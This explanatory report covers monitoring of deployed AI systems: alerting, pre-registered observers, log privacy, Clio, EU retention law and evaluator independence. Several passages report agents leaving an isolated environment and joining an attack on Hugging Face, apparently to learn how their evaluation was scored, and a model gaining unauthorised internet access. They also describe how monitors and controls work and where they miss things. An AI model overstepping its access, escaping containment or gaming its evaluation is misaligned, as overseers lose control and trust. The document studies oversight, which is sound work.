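False alarms limit what OpenAI can do with the results. According to Diario TI, only alerts from the training of its most advanced models can notify staff at any hour. Staff handle most other alerts during office hours, and OpenAI has turned off such notifications for internal coding traffic. When customers use its most cyber-capable models, OpenAI does not routinely send cases to its own human reviewers, although the system can pause a conversation and alert a business customer. Business customers that want human review of those sessions will have to arrange it themselves.

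OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the Hugging Face incident. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before the original breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI reconstructed the incident itself, having already studied it, and nobody outside the company has published a check of the result. A real case from September is more convincing. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system flagged a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

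One success still doesn't give a detection rate, and OpenAI's October account didn't include one. In it, the company reported that monitors based on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more cases than those based on two related models, but acknowledged that it had tuned the instructions for Sol. Outsiders can't do the million-session calculation for OpenAI's system because the company hasn't published the sensitivity or specificity.

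### An observer with rules fixed in advance

The people who build a monitor usually also decide when it is ready and what its results mean. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, tried to limit the resulting bias through pre-registration, a practice from experimental science in which researchers fix their rules before they look at the data.

Wu, an independent researcher, runs an agent system that produces regular digests and analyses. In an earlier study of the system, people reading the output as ordinary users found about 70% of its silent failures, while thousands of automated tests kept passing. In the most worrying failures, the system turned an internal error into plausible text. In one case it wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" that it had pieced together from error pages.

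The new observer starts with five fixed rules, such as a search for error codes in text meant for users. If a rule fires, a language model examines the text and must quote its evidence word for word. Software discards any quotation that isn't in the text. Wu added this safeguard after the observer reported a defect that didn't exist in its first week.

In an offline test, the observer's rules caught all six known failures and raised no alarm on four good outputs, but they missed all four failures of a new kind. Wu had written the rules from past incidents, so catching the known failures shows only that the rules work as intended. Of the 24 incidents on file, 16 had left no text for a user to read, so no such observer could have caught them.

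The observer first ran in "shadow mode", in which it recorded verdicts that had no effect. Before reading the results, Wu set three conditions for switching it on:

- no recurring false alarm remained unfixed;
- the observer had made at least one confirmed finding, or had raised no alarms at all;
- quiet days cost almost nothing.

It raised no alarms in 26 days and met all three conditions. The second condition is too weak, however, because a monitor that can't detect anything would also meet it.

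The observer then ran live for 12 recorded days and again flagged nothing. Its precision, the share of its flags that were real, was therefore zero divided by zero. The rules required Wu to report this as undefined and didn't allow Wu to claim 100% precision on the grounds that there were no false alarms. Wu accepts that the live data can't show whether the observer had nothing to catch or was unable to catch what was there.

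According to the abstract, Wu froze the rules for analysing the live period before that period began. The body of the paper dates the rules to 31 July, several days after the observer went live, and claims only that nobody had read the live data by then. The observer flagged nothing, so the late date probably made no difference to the result.

Checking the switch before using it was more useful than the live data. Wu found that the setting would never have reached the program, so the observer would have stayed in shadow mode while everyone believed it was live. The observer's automated tests had also been writing invented failures into its production records for about two months. These were two of ten faults in the observer itself. In another, it read only the first 2,000 characters of a healthy report and flagged the report as cut off. The observer's ordinary operation alone did not reveal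 any of the ten faults.

The study covers one system, and Wu labelled the incidents with the help of an AI assistant that had also helped build the observer. No independent reviewer took part, so agreement between reviewers could not be measured. By 5 October, the observer had added 56 live records without flagging anything. On 18 August, however, Wu had read a routine nightly report and noticed two wrong credibility labels that the observer had let through. Wu wrote a sixth rule to catch them that day, and still spends half an hour a week reading the output as a user would.

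## Participation, privacy and the handling of data

Anyone who reads an AI system's sessions also reads what people typed into it. A pilot may turn an observer away, whereas an AI system cannot refuse monitoring. But the people in the log may have a right to know about the monitoring, to object to it or to refuse it.

### Whose data the log contains

A session can involve several people. Suppose a claims handler at an insurer asks an AI agent to assess a car accident. The log will contain the handler's questions, the policyholder's medical letter and the name of the other driver. The handler probably knows that the insurer logs the agent's work, and the policyholder may have skimmed a privacy notice, but the other driver knows nothing about the logging.

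People also tell chatbots sensitive things. In the survey behind *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 47.0% of respondents had used ChatGPT for advice on health and wellness, 35.3% for personal finances, 26.7% for mental health support and 12.7% for legal guidance. Their views on whether a use of chatbot data was appropriate depended mainly on the conditions attached to it, such as consent and anonymity.

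The simplest arrangement is notice, in which the organisation tells people that it logs and reviews sessions but does not ask their permission. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, an EU training text, recommends a privacy notice in simple language. It adds that users should be told about logging and reuse even when the stored data might not be personal.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that gives notice of the review also needs a legal basis for using personal data. Consent is one of six such bases, but employers can seldom rely on it, because an employee who fears the consequences of refusing is not choosing freely. Employers more often rely on a legitimate interest, which they must weigh against the employees' own interests and rights.

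With opt-in, an organisation includes people only if they agree. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used opt-in for part of a research pilot in 2026. Its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) states that the sessions from Claude Code, its coding agent, came only from consumers who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models.

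Under an opt-out system, the organisation includes people unless they object. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, excluded users who had opted out of sharing their messages for model training. It therefore also excluded any who objected to training but would not have minded the research. Separate settings for training, research and safety monitoring would probably exclude fewer people.

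A contract can also exclude a whole company, regardless of what its employees prefer. Both Anthropic's pilot and OpenAI's study omitted business customers, so they provide little evidence about what happens inside firms. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work on two further obstacles to sharing logs between organisations. The logs may contain personal data that nobody can legally share without consent, and a supplier may have promised its business customers not to share them.

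None of these arrangements gives the other driver in the insurance claim a real choice, so the insurer can protect people in that position only by handling the data carefully.

### How refusals bias the sample

Refusals do little harm to an estimate if the people who refuse are like everyone else. Let *o* be the share of sessions that refusals remove, *p*₁ the prevalence of a problem in the sessions that remain and *p*₀ its prevalence in the removed ones. A random sample of the remaining sessions estimates *p*₁, so on average the error is

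measured prevalence − true prevalence = *o* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀).

Suppose 20% of sessions drop out, and the problem occurs in 1% of the remaining sessions and 3% of the missing ones. The true prevalence is 1.4%, but the deployer will measure about 1.0%. As with any gap in the log, reading more of the remaining sessions does not correct the error.

Such a difference is plausible because lawyers and human resources staff have more reason than most to opt out, and their questions may be harder for the system. The bias can be in the opposite direction if the people who opt out are careful users who write clear instructions.

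OpenAI's study shows how this can affect a published figure. Chatterji and colleagues counted every message on consumer plans, an average of 2,627 million a day in late June 2025. But they estimated that 27% of these messages were for work from a sample that excluded, among others, everyone who had opted out of training. To use invented numbers, if the excluded users had sent 20% of the messages and half of those were for work, the true share would have been 32%. Outsiders have no way to find out the real numbers.

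A deployer can correct part of the bias by weighting, as in a stratified sample. Suppose the legal and sales departments each have 10,000 sessions a month. Refusals leave 4,000 legal sessions, with a failure rate of 4%, and 9,500 sales sessions, with a failure rate of 1%. Pooling them gives 255 failures in 13,500 sessions, or 1.9%. Weighting each department by its share of all sessions, one half, raises the estimate to 2.5%. The weighted estimate is right only if the lawyers who refused have the same failure rate as those who did not.

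To check that assumption, the deployer could ask people who refuse whether they would permit something narrower, such as counting their failed tool calls without storing any text. If failed calls are twice as common among them, the figure based on everyone else is probably too low.

### Protecting the sessions that remain

Removing identifiers is usually the first step. Software replaces names, addresses and account numbers before anyone reads the session, so a reviewer is less likely to recognise a neighbour and a leaked file does less damage. But the text is rarely anonymous afterwards. *Trust No Bot* (2024) examined WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from which identifiers had already been removed once, and still detected personal information in over 70% of queries. Some of that information may be harmless, such as a celebrity's name. Almost 15% of queries mentioned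 a sensitive topic, such as drug use, that no identifier filter would look for.

Anonymized conversations can still give clues about the writer. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) examines this risk by asking a language model to predict users' demographic characteristics from their ChatGPT conversations.

Removing identifiers can hide faults. If the software replaces two customers' names with the same blank, a reviewer cannot see that the agent sent one customer's refund to the other. Consistent codes, such as "Customer A" and "Customer B", solve this, but the GDPR still counts coded records as personal data if the organisation holds the key that links codes to names.

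Under restricted access, only named reviewers can open sessions, and the system records which sessions they open. This protects people from curious colleagues and from managers looking for evidence against them. It can also exclude a claims specialist who would have recognised a mistake.

Short retention limits what a later data breach can expose, and prevents the organisation from finding new uses for old conversations. It also prevents reviewers from returning to old sessions with new questions or checking them against outcomes that are known only later. If a fraud takes 120 days to confirm and the deployer deletes sessions after 30, the session will be gone before reviewers can check it against the outcome. One compromise is to delete the text early but keep the reviewer's codes, the model version and the chance of selection, but then nobody can recode the session if a definition changes.

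Aggregation means reporting only on groups above a minimum size, which makes it harder to single out one person. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that OpenAI's researchers linked ChatGPT use to data about users' jobs and education in a "clean room", a secure environment that released results only for groups of at least 100 users. Under that rule, a firm with 150 employees could report almost nothing, and even a minimum of ten would exclude results for a legal team of eight.

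Readers can sometimes work out the size of a hidden group by subtraction. In Anthropic's example, 70% of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, so the one remaining conversation must have shown high frustration. Anthropic does not consider this a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or organisation. That could easily happen in a small workplace, where colleagues may know who was having a bad week.

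The organisation can also have a model analyse the sessions so that no person reads the raw text. This gives users more privacy and spares reviewers repetitive and sometimes distressing work, but people can't easily check the model's judgement. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying conversations.

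### How Clio works

Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, combines most of these measures. It finds patterns across millions of conversations in five steps (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024).

1. Extraction. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants, while leaving out private details. If Ana Ruiz of 14 Elm Street asks for help getting her deposit back, the answer might be "write a letter asking a landlord to return a deposit".
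2. Clustering. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. An algorithm called k-means then assigns each answer to the nearest of *k* group centres, recalculates the centres and repeats until the groups settle. Clio drops groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. Summarising. A model reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
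4. Privacy check. A model reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
5. Arranging. Clio sorts the groups into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and move down to narrower topics.

The definition of private information covers individuals and small groups, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations would cost about $49 at 2024 prices, far less than paying people to read them.

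#### How well it did in tests

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, spread over 20 known topics. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a separate set of conversations about harmful subjects, which a safety team most needs to sort correctly. They think part of the drop came from the test itself, because Claude was reluctant to write realistic harmful conversations and some of the topics overlapped.

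People also checked Claude's summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. The most common fault was that summaries of long conversations left out some of the user's requests.

The privacy test used 5,000 real conversations and an automated auditor, which scored text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2. After extraction, this fell to about 1.5%. None of the final group descriptions scored below 4.

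That is a good result, but the last step covers far fewer items than the first. If each group held about 100 conversations, as the paper assumes in its cost estimate, there were only about 50 descriptions to check. Finding no private information in 50 descriptions is consistent with a true rate of up to 6%, by the rule of three. The auditor was also a language model. It classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, but the researchers had made the private examples by inserting fictional details into clean descriptions, so it may do less well on subtler clues.

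#### Safety investigations

Anthropic has also used Clio to enforce its rules, with weaker privacy protections. In these runs, Clio does not apply the minimum group sizes or the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, a help page for users, promises that employees have no access to raw conversations, but the promise covers only Clio's study of broad patterns. An organisation that uses one tool for both purposes should explain both in its notice.

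The safety runs found things that reading single sessions would probably have missed. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together the conversations showed a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts.

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. They had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating in each group with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the researchers looked at the groups where they differed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A deployer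 could use the same comparison to decide which sessions its human reviewers should read next.

### Fixed categories and open-ended groups

OpenAI's 2025 study took a simpler approach. Chatterji and colleagues randomly sampled about 1.1 million conversations and chose one message from each. Software removed identifiers, and language models then used some of the preceding messages as context to sort each message into categories the researchers had defined in advance. No one on the research team saw the content of any message.

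Fixed categories are better for measuring how common something is. The study could report that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and someone could repeat the measurement a year later with the same definitions. But fixed categories cannot reveal a use that nobody thought to list, and finding such uses is Clio's main strength.

Clio's groups are a poor basis for measuring prevalence. Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data will produce different groups, and that small differences in how Claude words its answers can split one topic into several. It recommends measuring prevalence with fixed categories and then using open-ended groups to see what each category contains. A deployer could count "wrong refund" cases using a fixed definition, then group them to look for common causes.

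Anthropic's 2026 pilot allowed both kinds of question. Three outside research groups wrote the questions, and Claude answered them for conversations from April and May 2026.

| | Clio paper | ChatGPT study | Anthropic's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Main sample | 1 million Claude.ai conversations | One message from each of about 1.1 million conversations | About 250,000 conversations for each research group |
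| Left out | Business customers | Business customers, users who opted out of training, under-18s, logged-out users, deleted conversations | Business customers, Claude Code users who had not opted in |
| Method | Open-ended groups | Fixed categories | Both |

A Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, users gave Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. METR's part of the pilot has the most bearing on agents because it studied Claude Code. METR asked Claude to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI and compared the estimate with the time the task actually took. According to Anthropic, the early results suggest that newer models save users more time.

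METR also found that Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. This is encouraging, but the correlation would be perfect even if Claude doubled the true time for every task, which would make the estimated savings far too large. The people who opted in may also use the agent differently from those who did not. These results measure time saved, so they don't show how often the agent did something it should not have done.

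Researchers can check the companies' figures against donated conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its main title with OpenAI's paper, collected conversations from people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It sorted them into OpenAI's published categories so that a direct comparison could show where the company's account is incomplete. Every donor chose to take part, but people who donate their conversations may be as unrepresentative of users as people who opt out.

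#### Testing the privacy of the results

Before publishing the pilot's results, Anthropic gave them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users. They identified nobody but linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) shows on a local copy of Clio that a deliberate attack could still extract private information, and disputes that Anthropic's audit rules this out.

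### What the summaries miss

The most serious gap is in detecting rare events. If a sample contains 250,000 conversations and the minimum group size is 50, a problem that occurs once in 10,000 conversations will appear about 25 times, which is too few to form a group. Clio will drop those cases or merge them into a broader group. The minimum protects privacy by keeping one person's medical question from appearing as its own group, but it also hides a disastrous mistake that an agent makes only once. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

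The summaries also can't establish what a user intended. A question about the maximum safe dose of a drug could come from a nurse or from someone planning to harm themselves, and the two conversations may look identical. The summaries don't show what the user did with the answer either. Tamkin and colleagues add that someone could spread a harmful project over several requests to different models, so that no single company sees enough of it to notice.

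Badly worded questions also cause errors. If asked "What did the assistant do wrong?", Claude will find a fault in every conversation. Anthropic gives the example of a question about users' attitudes to running, where Claude might decide that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running. The remedy is to allow "nothing notable" as an answer. Anthropic removed one question from the results it gave the Oxford group because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

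The group descriptions also tend to exaggerate, because Clio's instructions favour naming harmful behaviour clearly. Clio can describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". Anthropic also points out that the accuracy figures in the 2024 paper apply to the topics of conversations. They do not apply to judgements of how the model behaved, which routine monitoring needs most.

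A deployer can still use such summaries to decide where to look, but they don't replace the random sample that people read, so the questions of consent and access remain.

### How long EU law requires logs to be kept

The GDPR allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as their purpose requires. The EU's AI Act, however, sets a minimum retention period for logs from "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring and credit scoring. Article 19 requires providers (the Act's term for those who develop a system or have it developed and put it on the market) to keep the logs that the system generates automatically for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 gives deployers the same duty for logs under their control. Both articles allow exceptions where other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

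Article 26 also requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Deployers of some high-risk systems must tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Neither duty gives anyone a right to refuse. These duties usually don't apply to an ordinary writing assistant, but the GDPR's notice rules still do if its logs contain personal data.

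The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The GDPR applies in the meantime, so a deployer cannot use the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs to justify keeping everything now.

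The two laws conflict less than they appear to. The Act requires a record of events but, for most systems, does not require the full text of every session. A deployer can probably keep times, model versions, tool calls and outcomes for six months or more, and delete the text once reviewers have finished with it. Keeping data for longer needs a more specific reason than that it might be useful one day. A lender has such a reason if borrowers who default typically do so after two years, because it can't otherwise check the system's predictions.

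### When monitoring the assistant becomes monitoring the staff

An AI assistant's log is also a record of the assistant's users. It can show who asked how to do a basic part of their job, who drafted a complaint about a manager and who asked about maternity leave. An employer that created the log to monitor the assistant may be tempted to use it on staff also.

In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), which predates the spread of AI assistants, an employee had set up a messaging account at his employer's request to answer customers' questions. The employer recorded his messages, including private ones to his brother and fiancée, and dismissed him for using the account for personal purposes. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania had failed to protect his private life. Among other things, the Romanian courts had not established whether the employer had told him in advance about the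 monitoring and its extent, and a rule against personal use was not enough notice.

Employers can argue that they have always checked work, for instance by recording customer calls. This argument is reasonable for anything an employee sends to a customer, but less convincing for conversations with an AI assistant, because people use assistants to try out half-formed ideas and ask questions they would be embarrassed to ask a colleague.

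The deployer can limit the monitoring to questions about the system. It can replace employees' names with codes, have someone outside their line of management hold the key, and report results only for groups above a minimum size. It can also agree in writing with staff representatives that the findings will not be used in appraisals or discipline, with a narrow exception for serious misconduct. Colleagues may still recognise someone's writing. A later manager may also want to break the agreement, so staff have more reason to trust it if their representatives can see a record of every request to identify someone.

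Monitoring can also protect employees. When a clerk approves a bad refund that an agent proposed, the log shows that the mistake began with the agent. But it could show that the clerk ignored a clear warning, so employees can fairly ask who will read it and why.

The AI Act gives another reason to keep the two purposes apart. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A deployer may therefore turn a quality check into a high-risk system if its automated monitor begins to score the clerks as well as the agent.

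The amount of monitoring can also depend on how people use the system. Stein and Dunlop suggest gathering more information about industrial AI and less about consumer products, where privacy matters more. They warn that government scanning of consumers' chats would limit political freedom. They also mention arguments for restricting usage monitoring to businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries.

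A similar distinction makes sense inside a company. If an agent processes refunds overnight, the deployer can log every step with little effect on its staff, although it still has to protect the customers' data. For a writing assistant that employees use all day, the deployer could collect only aggregate counts and read only the sessions that employees agree to share. Its estimate of the failure rate would be less reliable, but employees would have less reason to move their work to personal accounts.

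## Who observes, and how independent they are

The people who see the most of what an AI system does also tend to have the most to lose if problems are found. For example, the manager of an AI agent that issues refunds knows better than anyone why its instructions changed, but has a reason not to look for overpayments, because the manager would have to explain them to the board. Observers with nothing to lose often see very little of the system.

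### The possible observers

The product team, which builds or runs the system, can see the full log and every change, and can often fix a fault the day it finds it. But its bonuses and launch dates may depend on good results, and it usually decided what counts as a failure.

A separate internal team, such as a risk or safety department, can read the same sessions without answering to the product manager, but it still has the same employer. OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in an outside investigation of the company. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the ostensible reason was that they inappropriately shared information with outside collaborators. He leaves open whether the dismissals were justified, but thinks they may discourage others from talking to outsiders.

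The deployer can see what happened after the system gave its answer, which the developer often can't. Researchers at a health system that used Epic's first sepsis model found the weakness in it. However, a deployer has usually paid for the system and may be liable for its mistakes, so it has reasons to prefer favorable results.

A paid auditor has whatever access the contract provides and usually wants to be hired again. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for weeks or months but remains employed by another organisation. Working there can give the evaluator access to unreleased models and the people who train them, for as long as the developer allows it.

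Regulators can demand documents and order changes, and a company can't dismiss them. They often have fewer specialists than the companies they oversee, and many of their actions follow an incident. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general alleges the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

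Outside researchers can publish what they like, but they usually see only the public product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely shows a test's exact conditions or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings.

### The case for insiders and the case for outsiders

Insiders understand the work the system does. If an agent refunds $40 to a customer who returned nothing, an outsider may record an error even though the product team knows that the item was recalled. Insiders can also respond quickly. When a model at OpenAI gained unauthorised internet access in September 2026, an employee was reviewing the alert within about 20 minutes, which an auditor who visits once a year could not have done.

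Security is another reason to keep monitoring in-house, since each additional reader raises the risk that a medical letter or a trade secret will leak. Some findings are also dangerous to share. After METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models, the company withheld much of the evidence. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that publishing the causes would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders also can't replace what a team learns about building a better product by reviewing its own failures every week, and the team may stop looking if somebody else does the reviewing.

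One reason to use outside observers is that they have found problems in companies' own monitoring and evaluation. Michigan's researchers measured a much lower accuracy for the sepsis model than Epic had reported. METR and Redwood Research found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that a section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. In each case the company had more data than the outsiders, so a lack of data can't fully explain these problems. OpenAI itself argued in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments protect against blind spots.

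Even a perfectly honest insider has a problem with credibility, because readers can't distinguish the honest all-clear from a self-serving one. Let *q* be the chance, before anyone looks, that a system has a serious fault. Let *b* be the chance that the observer gives the all-clear even though the fault exists, and assume that a sound system always gets the all-clear. After an all-clear, the chance that the fault is there is

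*q* × *b* ÷ (*q* × *b* + 1 − *q*).

Suppose the chance of a fault, *q*, is 20%. If the chance that the product team would miss the fault or play it down, *b*, is 80%, the team's all-clear lowers the chance of a fault only to 17%. An all-clear from an outsider with good access, whose *b* is 30%, lowers it to 7%. But if the outsider sees so little that *b* is 70%, the all-clear lowers it only to 15%. These numbers are invented, but they show why independence is worth little without access.

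For most deployers, it makes sense for insiders to read sessions regularly and for outsiders to check a random sample of their work. If an outsider re-reads 300 randomly chosen sessions that the insiders passed and finds no missed problems, then by the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that at most 1% of passed sessions contain one. At five minutes a session, this check takes 25 hours.

### Five tests of independence

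The label "third-party" doesn't guarantee much independence. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) developed a review process and tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They define a third party as someone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this definition would include someone in another department of the same company. They also say that outsiders may lack access to critical data, while internal auditors may have conflicts of interest.

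Five questions with checkable answers help establish how independent an observer is: who pays, who draws the sample, who holds the data, who may publish, and who can require a change. The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made with outside evaluators in late 2026 show how much the answers can differ.

#### Who pays

An auditor may also depend on a client for income beyond the audit fee. If it earns $1 million from an audit and $50 million from other work for the same client, bad findings put both sums at risk. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic is paying Accenture, its first named embedded evaluator, directly for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business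 group. It also describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is taking no payment from OpenAI for its assessment, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI covers the computing, equipment and workspace. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR also took no payment for its study of Anthropic, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units AI companies use to measure use of their models.

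Observers can have social as well as financial ties to AI companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

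#### Who draws the sample

An outsider who receives 3,000 sessions chosen by the product team can't calculate a failure rate from them. The outsider should draw the sample at random from the complete list, check the list against an independent count, and record every session the company withholds. Withheld sessions, like gaps in the log, quickly widen the range of possible failure rates. If the company withholds 60 of 3,000 sampled sessions and the outsider finds 30 failures in the rest, the failure rate in the full sample could be from 1% to 3%.

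Transluce may request more access during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This lets readers judge how serious the gaps in the evidence are, though it doesn't fill them.

#### Who holds the data

In a LOSA, a neutral party can hold the records. Embedded evaluators usually work on the developer's equipment, so the original records stay with the company being assessed. This helps protect users' privacy, but the company could alter or delete a record before the evaluator asks for it.

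A company can keep its own log and still let an outsider check it. When a session ends, software calculates a hash of the record, a short code that would be different if the text were edited, and sends it to the outsider. If the outsider later samples that session, they can tell whether the record is missing or altered. The outsider never has to store the conversation, but the company will need to explain any records it deleted at a user's request.

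#### Who may publish

A developer may be able to veto the whole report or only to remove confidential details. In the second case, it matters whether the evaluator can tell readers that something is missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely. Because of this disclosure, readers know that they can't check those conclusions.

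Observers can face tighter limits on publishing what staff tell them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. According to thezvi, OpenAI may also request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Employees are often the best source on problems that the documents omit, so the attestation rule applies to some of the most valuable evidence.

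#### Who can require a change

Evaluators can recommend a change, but none of these agreements is known to let them order one. Gyges correctly objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This is the main difference between an embedded evaluator and a bank supervisor.

Publication still provides some check on a company, because a published review can include conclusions the company would not welcome. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

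#### The arrangements compared

The table applies the five tests to each type of observer. The row on embedded evaluators reflects the agreements of late 2026, and the other rows describe what is usually the case.

| Observer | Who pays | Who draws the sample | Who holds the data | Who may publish | Who can require a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product team | The company | The team | The company | The company | The team, for its own product |
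| Separate internal team | The company | The team, if it has its own access to the log | The company | The company | Management |
| Deployer | The deployer | The deployer, from its own sessions | The deployer, often with the developer | The deployer, unless its contract forbids it | The deployer, for its own set-up but not the model |
| Paid auditor | Usually the company under audit | Depends on the contract | The company | Often only the company | Management |
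| Embedded evaluator | The developer (Accenture) or the evaluator (Transluce) | The evaluator, within limits set by the developer | Mostly the developer | Varies from approval by the developer to publication after redactions | The developer |
| Regulator | The public or an industry levy | The regulator, where the law allows | The company, with copies to the regulator | The regulator, within confidentiality law | The regulator |
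| Outside researchers | Grants or universities | The researchers, from public or donated material | The researchers | The researchers | Nobody, except through publicity |

No observer does well on every test and also sees everything. An ordinary deployer can cheaply improve its own position by having a computer draw the sample, asking a department that doesn't run the system to read it, and giving that department a written right to take its findings to the board. These steps stop the product manager from choosing the cases or holding back the result, but they don't make the department independent of the company.

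### Frontier AI auditing

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues set out the fullest proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading developers. They call it frontier AI auditing: third parties would rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims, using deep and secure access to non-public information. The audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction. It would examine the whole organisation, including how the company uses its models internally and makes safety decisions.

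The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally.
- AAL-2 involves more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a wider look at risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
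- AAL-3 and AAL-4 would take still less on trust. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out material deception by the company. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

The advice on timing is the most useful part for routine monitoring. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so periodic reviews are enough, with an additional review after a new model or a serious incident. Software should continuously monitor things that change quickly, such as a model's behaviour and settings. Each finding should come with the conditions under which it holds, and expire when they no longer do. For example, an audit of a refund agent would lapse when the deployer replaced the model, even if the certificate had six months left.

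Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships and wait out a cooling-off period before moving to or from an AI company. They propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a separate body to oversee the auditors.

Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to benefit from demand for this work. The paper bases its argument on practice in other industries. It can't show that frontier AI audits prevent harm, because nobody has yet carried out the kind of audit it recommends at the higher levels.

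### An investigation after the event

Outsiders can investigate an incident after it happens. After investigating the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, METR reported on 26 August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined it, apparently in large part to learn how their evaluation was scored.

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another nonprofit, did the work. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, or at most 18 person-days. METR's study of Anthropic that autumn took roughly 140 person-days, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks.

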